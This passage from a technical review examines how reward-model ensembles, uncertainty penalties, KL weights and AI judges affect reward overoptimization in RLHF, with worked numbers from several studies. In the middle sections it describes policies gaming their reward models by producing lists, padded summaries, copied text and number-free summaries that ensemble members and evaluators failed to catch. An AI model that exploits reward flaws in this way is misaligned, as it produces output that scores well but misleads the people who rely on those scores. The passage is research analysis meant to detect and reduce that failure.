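The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum or penalized mean reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and the resulting policy was considerably worse.

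Much of the gain in best-of-n sampling probably comes from averaging. In Gao and colleagues' simple model of a gold score X plus independent noise Z, the true benefit of picking the highest-scoring answer is proportional to

Var(X) / √(Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If both variances are 1, this is 0.71. Averaging five members with independent errors reduces Var(Z) to 0.2 and raises the result to 0.91, an improvement of 29%. If noisy labels raised Var(Z) to 5 before averaging, the improvement would be 73%. These variances are invented, and errors in a real ensemble are not independent, so the close match with the measured gains is partly luck. But the calculation shows that gains of this size do not require an uncertainty estimate, and the mean, which ignores disagreement, also produced measured gains. The uncertainty estimate helped most clearly when the labels were noisy, because the minimum and the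 penalized mean then kept the gold score from falling.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the ensemble's members during reinforcement learning. With clean labels, the variance started small and nearly tripled when the policy maximized the mean, but rose only a little when the policy maximized the penalized mean. With noisy labels, the variance started much higher and grew by a factor of about 2.5 under the mean and about 20% under the penalized mean with λ = 0.1.

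The difference at the start is direct evidence that an ensemble's members disagree less when their training labels are less noisy. The lower variance was appropriate in this simulation because the gold model's labels were correct by definition and the members had learned more from them. A consistent AI judge would probably produce similarly low variance, but that variance would reflect how well the members had learned the judge's preferences. Replacing noisy human labels with the judge's labels would therefore weaken the penalty while introducing labeler error.

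### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles on human preference data and reached a less favorable conclusion. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, to test Gleave and Irving's suspicion that a shared pretrained model makes ensemble members too similar. Fine-tuning each version five times gave 25 reward models per task and size.

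The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs, but two models with different pretraining seeds gave the highest score to different answers out of 16 more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often, and they also overrated one another's top-scoring answers.

Ensembles therefore worked better when their members had different pretraining seeds. On summaries of Reddit posts, with reward models of 3 billion parameters, best-of-n answers beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining seed, and 90% with an ensemble whose members had different seeds. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores, so the gains came from better ranking. Across all the tests, the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall. The cautious rules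 did slightly better only for the smaller models on the Reddit summaries.

Even the more varied ensembles failed in several ways. List-formatted answers made up about 8% of both the preferred and rejected answers in the helpfulness data, but roughly half of the policy's output after reinforcement learning against the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much more of the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. The individual members showed the same tendencies, so their disagreement did not reveal the problem.

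Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. For example, suppose five members have learned to add 0.20, 0.21, 0.19, 0.20 and 0.20 to the reward for every 100 extra characters. At 1,000 extra characters, they give the five rewards for the padded answer above. Their disagreement and mean reward both grow with length, and with λ = 0.5 the penalized mean keeps rising until the answer has 500,000 extra characters.

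People labeled the preference data in these experiments, and their labels did not favor lists, so ensemble members can share an error even without a biased labeler. An AI labeler's bias would add another shared error. Varying the pretraining seed across members would not remove it, because they would all still learn from the same labels.

The amount of overoptimization detected also depended on the evaluator. Eisenstein and colleagues scored the policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with PaLM 2 Large, which was not trained on those data. The PaLM 2 scores revealed more overoptimization. A developer who evaluates a policy with the AI judge that labeled its training data will miss even more of it.

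### Tying the penalty to the KL weight

Coste and colleagues treated λ as a setting to choose by experiment and found that a fairly wide range of values worked. Hahami and colleagues derive a value for it instead. They start from a probability distribution p over an answer's reward and imagine an adversary who may replace it with a worse distribution Q, at a cost of τ times the KL divergence between the two. The answer's effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

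min over Q of [average reward under Q + τ · KL(Q ‖ p)] = −τ log(average of e^(−r/τ) under p).

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², this simplifies to

μ − s² / (2τ).

Here τ is the weight of the KL penalty on the policy, which Hahami and colleagues write as β. When τ is large, the adversary can change almost nothing, and the effective reward is close to the mean. As τ approaches zero, the effective reward approaches the minimum. The three rules that Coste and colleagues tested are therefore special cases or approximations of one formula, with λ = 1/(2τ) for the penalized mean.

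The table applies both versions of the formula to the first five rewards, 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 0.5.

| KL weight τ | Implied λ | Exact effective reward | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.47 | 1.52 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.66 | −0.12 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.52 | −16.5 |

At small values of τ, the approximation falls below the lowest reward any ensemble member gave. Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the ensemble's rewards can justify such a value. They still recommend the approximation as the default for small ensembles, because a few members provide little information about the distribution's exact shape. Even the variance estimate is rough, with a relative error of about 71% for five members.

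A KL weight of 0.01, which worked well for Coste and colleagues, would imply λ = 50. They used λ = 0.1 when they tracked the variance and λ = 0.5 for best-of-n sampling. This large gap suggests that λ and the KL weight should not be tied so directly. Hahami and colleagues say that the adversary's cost and the policy's KL weight have distinct roles and that they equate the two for simplicity. Their derivation also assumes caution. The same paper gives a Bayesian argument from the same distribution that arrives at μ + s²/(2τ), a bonus for uncertainty. It has no experiments that could settle which version works better.

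The derivation shows why calibration matters. Suppose an ensemble's standard deviations are all half what they should be, so its variances are a quarter of the correct size. A developer who tunes λ can make up for this by choosing a value four times as large, perhaps without noticing the error. Hahami and colleagues suspect that tuned weights have been compensating for miscalibration in this way. If τ fixes λ instead, the penalty stays at a quarter of its proper size.

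A decisive AI labeler can cause the opposite error. Suppose its labels inflate every reward difference fivefold, including the differences between members. The mean of the first five rewards rises from 1.70 to 8.5, but their variance rises 25-fold to 9.1, so the penalized mean with λ = 0.5 is 3.95. Another answer that every member rated at 1.0 now gets 5.0 from all of them and ranks higher, although before the inflation it ranked lower, with 1.0 against 1.52. Reducing λ to 0.1 would restore the original order.

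Choosing λ by experiment requires some measure of true quality. Coste and colleagues had the gold model for this, but a developer who tunes λ using the AI labeler's judgments will get the value that produces the outputs the labeler rates highest.

Adding a fixed allowance for labeler error to every answer's variance does not change the policy, because only differences between rewards affect it. With τ = 1, for example, adding 0.25 to every variance lowers every effective reward by 0.125. To change the policy, the added variance has to differ between answers, as the matrix B in the theory section allows.

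### A stronger KL penalty for uncertain answers

Banerjee and colleagues, whose ten linear reward heads disagreed widely about the same answers, use the variance differently. Their method leaves an uncertain answer's reward alone and makes it more expensive for the policy to change that answer's probability. Ordinary training maximizes the average of

r − log(π / π_ref),

and their version maximizes the average of

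r − s² log(π / π_ref),

where s² is the variance of the answer's reward. A high but uncertain reward therefore has less effect on the policy, which stays closer to its reference on that answer.

The experiment separates ranking from uncertainty unusually well, because both versions use the same rewards. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 small GPT-2 policies with each version. The average of the ten heads served as the reward, and a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The average true reward was 0.31 with ordinary training and 0.34 when training also used the variance estimate, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the variance of the true reward across the 80 policies fell from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share of policies that ended up worse than the reference fell from 29% to 5%. The uncertainty estimate made a bad outcome less likely without improving the average one,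 which is useful to a developer who trains only one policy.

It is less certain that the spread fell because the method uses the uncertainty of each answer. As the two objectives are written, the KL penalty has a weight of 1 in ordinary training and s² in the new method. If s² is mostly above 1, the new method also has a heavier penalty overall, which could reduce the spread by itself. Banerjee and colleagues measured average variances above 4 for their ten heads, although on other answers. A third group of policies, trained with a constant weight equal to the average variance, would separate the two effects.

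Similar tests used AI judges in place of the ensemble. A judge such as Gemini 2.0 Flash rated a text's aesthetic value as a range on a scale from 1 to 100, with a wider range if people were likely to disagree. The reward was a random draw from that range, so the uncertainty was meant to represent disagreement among people. With Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy, the share of policies that did worse than the reference fell from 36% to 7%. The average scores were again about equal.

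The improvements over the reference were tiny in these tests. If the results are roughly normally distributed, the reported risks imply that training raised the average score by at most about 0.2 points out of 100. The tests also defined the "true" reward as the midpoint of the judge's own range, which made the labeler error zero by construction. They therefore could not detect a consistent bias in the judge, such as overrating flowery writing.

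When Banerjee and colleagues narrowed the scale from 1–100 to 1–10, the variance of ordinary training fell from 4.5 times that of the new method to 1.8 times. They attribute the smaller benefit to smaller differences in uncertainty between answers. But ranges one tenth as wide have variances one hundredth as large, so the overall KL penalty also became much weaker.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

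A developer can also send uncertain comparisons to a stronger model. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a fast preference model with DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. The preference model, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and trained on about 6,800 human-labeled pairs, compares two answers directly instead of scoring each one. It uses a version of the Bayesian linear head to estimate how far a new pair lies from the training data, and pairs above a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1.

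As a control, Xu and colleagues sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. Both versions use the same preference model and judge, so any advantage over the control comes from the uncertainty estimate. The table shows the accuracy of both versions on RewardBench.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
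| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Sending 42.5% of the pairs to the judge gave most of the benefit of sending all of them. On RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, sending the most uncertain 44% gave an accuracy of 81.9%, against 77.1% for random pairs. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but sending them still gave higher accuracy for the same judging time. On RewardBench, the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took as long to judge as a random 42.5% and gave an accuracy 1.5 points higher.

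Xu and colleagues report a correlation between uncertainty and accuracy of only −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench, but even a signal this weak is enough to raise the share of errors among the pairs sent to the judge. The uncertainty estimate may also partly reflect the subject of the question. The preference model did little better than guessing on RM-Bench's math and coding pairs, where the judge was far more accurate, so sending all math and coding pairs to the judge might have worked well too.

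The gains were smaller when Xu and colleagues used the system to train a policy. On Arena-Hard, the policy's win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 28.5% when a random 17.5% of pairs went to the judge, and 29.8% when the most uncertain 18.3% did. Arena-Hard has about 500 prompts, so the standard error of each win rate is about 2 percentage points. In another run, sending a random 6.4% of pairs to the judge lowered the win rate to 26.5%, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. But all three uncertainty-based policies beat their random counterparts on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, so there may be a small real gain. The results do not show whether people would prefer the answers, because AI judges graded both benchmarks.

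Sending a pair to an AI judge also replaces errors from the preference model's limited training data with the judge's own errors. Xu and colleagues drop the preference model's uncertainty from the calculation for these pairs and treat the judge's verdict as nearly certain, assigning the winner a probability close to 1 unless the judge calls a tie. The pairs least like the human-labeled data can therefore have the largest effect on the policy, and any bias in the judge has the most influence on those pairs. Xu and colleagues mention that the most uncertain pairs could be sent to people instead, which would avoid this problem but cost more.

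If a consistent AI labeler had also supplied the training data, the threshold would probably need to change. The uncertainty formula is a weighted Laplace approximation, so inflated margins would raise the uncertainty of new pairs, and the same threshold would send more of them to the judge.

### A calibrated probability as the reward

A policy can also learn directly from the judge's probability. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trains Qwen3-1.7B on math problems, using its decision model's probability that an answer is correct as the reward. Two constants calibrate this probability. They are fitted to 1,024 labeled answers from other chatbots before training and then stay fixed. The policy writes eight answers to each problem, and training reinforces those with rewards above the group's average.

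For comparison, other policies learned from random rewards, from the answer key, or from an ordinary judge with the same 27-billion-parameter base model and calibration procedure. The ordinary judge's reward came from its token probabilities. The table shows each policy's accuracy on new problems and each judge's ECE and AUROC on the answers its policy wrote during training.

| Reward | Accuracy on new problems | ECE | AUROC |
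|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% | – | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – | – |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 0.141 | 0.943 |
| Decision model | 76.8% | 0.074 | 0.956 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – | – |

The decision model worked about as well as the answer key, and the result with random rewards shows that training alone does not explain the gain. The decision model's advantage over the ordinary judge is 1.3 points (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1), so it may be due to chance. If the advantage is real, better ranking could explain it as easily as better calibration, because the decision model was ahead on both. When a group contained only one correct answer, the decision model ranked it first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the ordinary judge.

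Better calibration has limited influence in this kind of training. Adding 0.1 to the reward of every answer in a group changes nothing, since training uses only the differences from the group's average. The calibration step also preserves the order of the answers and changes only the gaps between them. One could isolate its effect by training a policy on the same decision model's uncalibrated probabilities.

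The decision model showed no sign of overoptimization. Its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout the 100 training steps. But the ordinary judge's average reward also stayed below the true accuracy, by 0.09 to 0.13, even though the judge had a larger calibration error. Neither policy had moved far enough to show whether calibration would delay overoptimization in a longer run. The experiment also covers only math, with one small policy and a single run per reward. The company behind the paper built the decision model.

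The calibration did not hold when the policy trained only on problems that it usually got wrong. The decision model gave these answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct. The policy reached 74.1% accuracy on new problems, compared with 75.3% for one trained with the answer key on the same hard problems, although this difference may also be due to chance. The reward in this run included partial credit for correct steps, so wrong answers received 0.41 on average and correct ones 0.73. That gap is about a third of the gap the answer key gives.

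*Calibrated Decision Rewards* proposes recalibrating on about a hundred labeled answers to hard problems. These labels are easy to get in math, where an answer key can supply them. Recalibrating a preference reward model in the same way would require new human votes on the policy's current answers, collected again as the policy changes.
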